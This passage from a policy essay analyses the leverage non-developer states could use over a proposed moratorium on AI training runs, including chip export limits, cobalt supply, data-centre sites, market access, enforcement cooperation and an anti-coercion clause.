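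The four governments couldn't stop a training run by restricting exports, because the chips are already in the data centre, but the effect would build up over time. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that got no new chips for a year would end up with 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Restrictions on chipmaking machines would take longer to work, since factories could keep using those they already owned. The United States could also retaliate, because the four governments are close American allies or depend on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts.

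Minerals give some poorer states a similar means of pressure. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 to raise the price and later replaced the ban with quotas. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so a cut-off would hurt carmakers far more than AI companies. Few countries have a mineral that AI companies need urgently and can't get elsewhere.

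Control over electricity and sites matters most when companies train abroad. Malaysia could shut down the data centre in Johor within hours, but it has no such power over one in Texas. Control over market access also gives countries leverage over companies that train at home. The American company in the example promised not to sell access to its new model, so banning that model would cost it nothing. The European Union, with about 450 million people, could instead exclude the company's other products until the training run stopped. That would hurt the company quickly, but it would also hurt European businesses that relied on those products.

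Non-developer states get their broadest leverage from enforcement. The United States and China need other governments to inspect data centres, stop chip smuggling and refuse to host forbidden training runs, since another country could otherwise catch up with them. Premise 4 also applies to some of these states, and they can ask for votes in return for their help. Their bargaining power is greatest before they sign, and it varies widely because a country with large data centres or ports has much more to offer than Tuvalu.

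In the shipping dispute, the United States could threaten governments one at a time. A moratorium could make this harder by requiring members to share the cost when an applicant punishes one of them over a vote. A European Union law of this kind, adopted in 2023, lets the EU respond with trade restrictions when another country tries to coerce a member state. Non-developer states with little leverage would gain most from such a clause, but it would work only if the richer ones were willing to pay for it.
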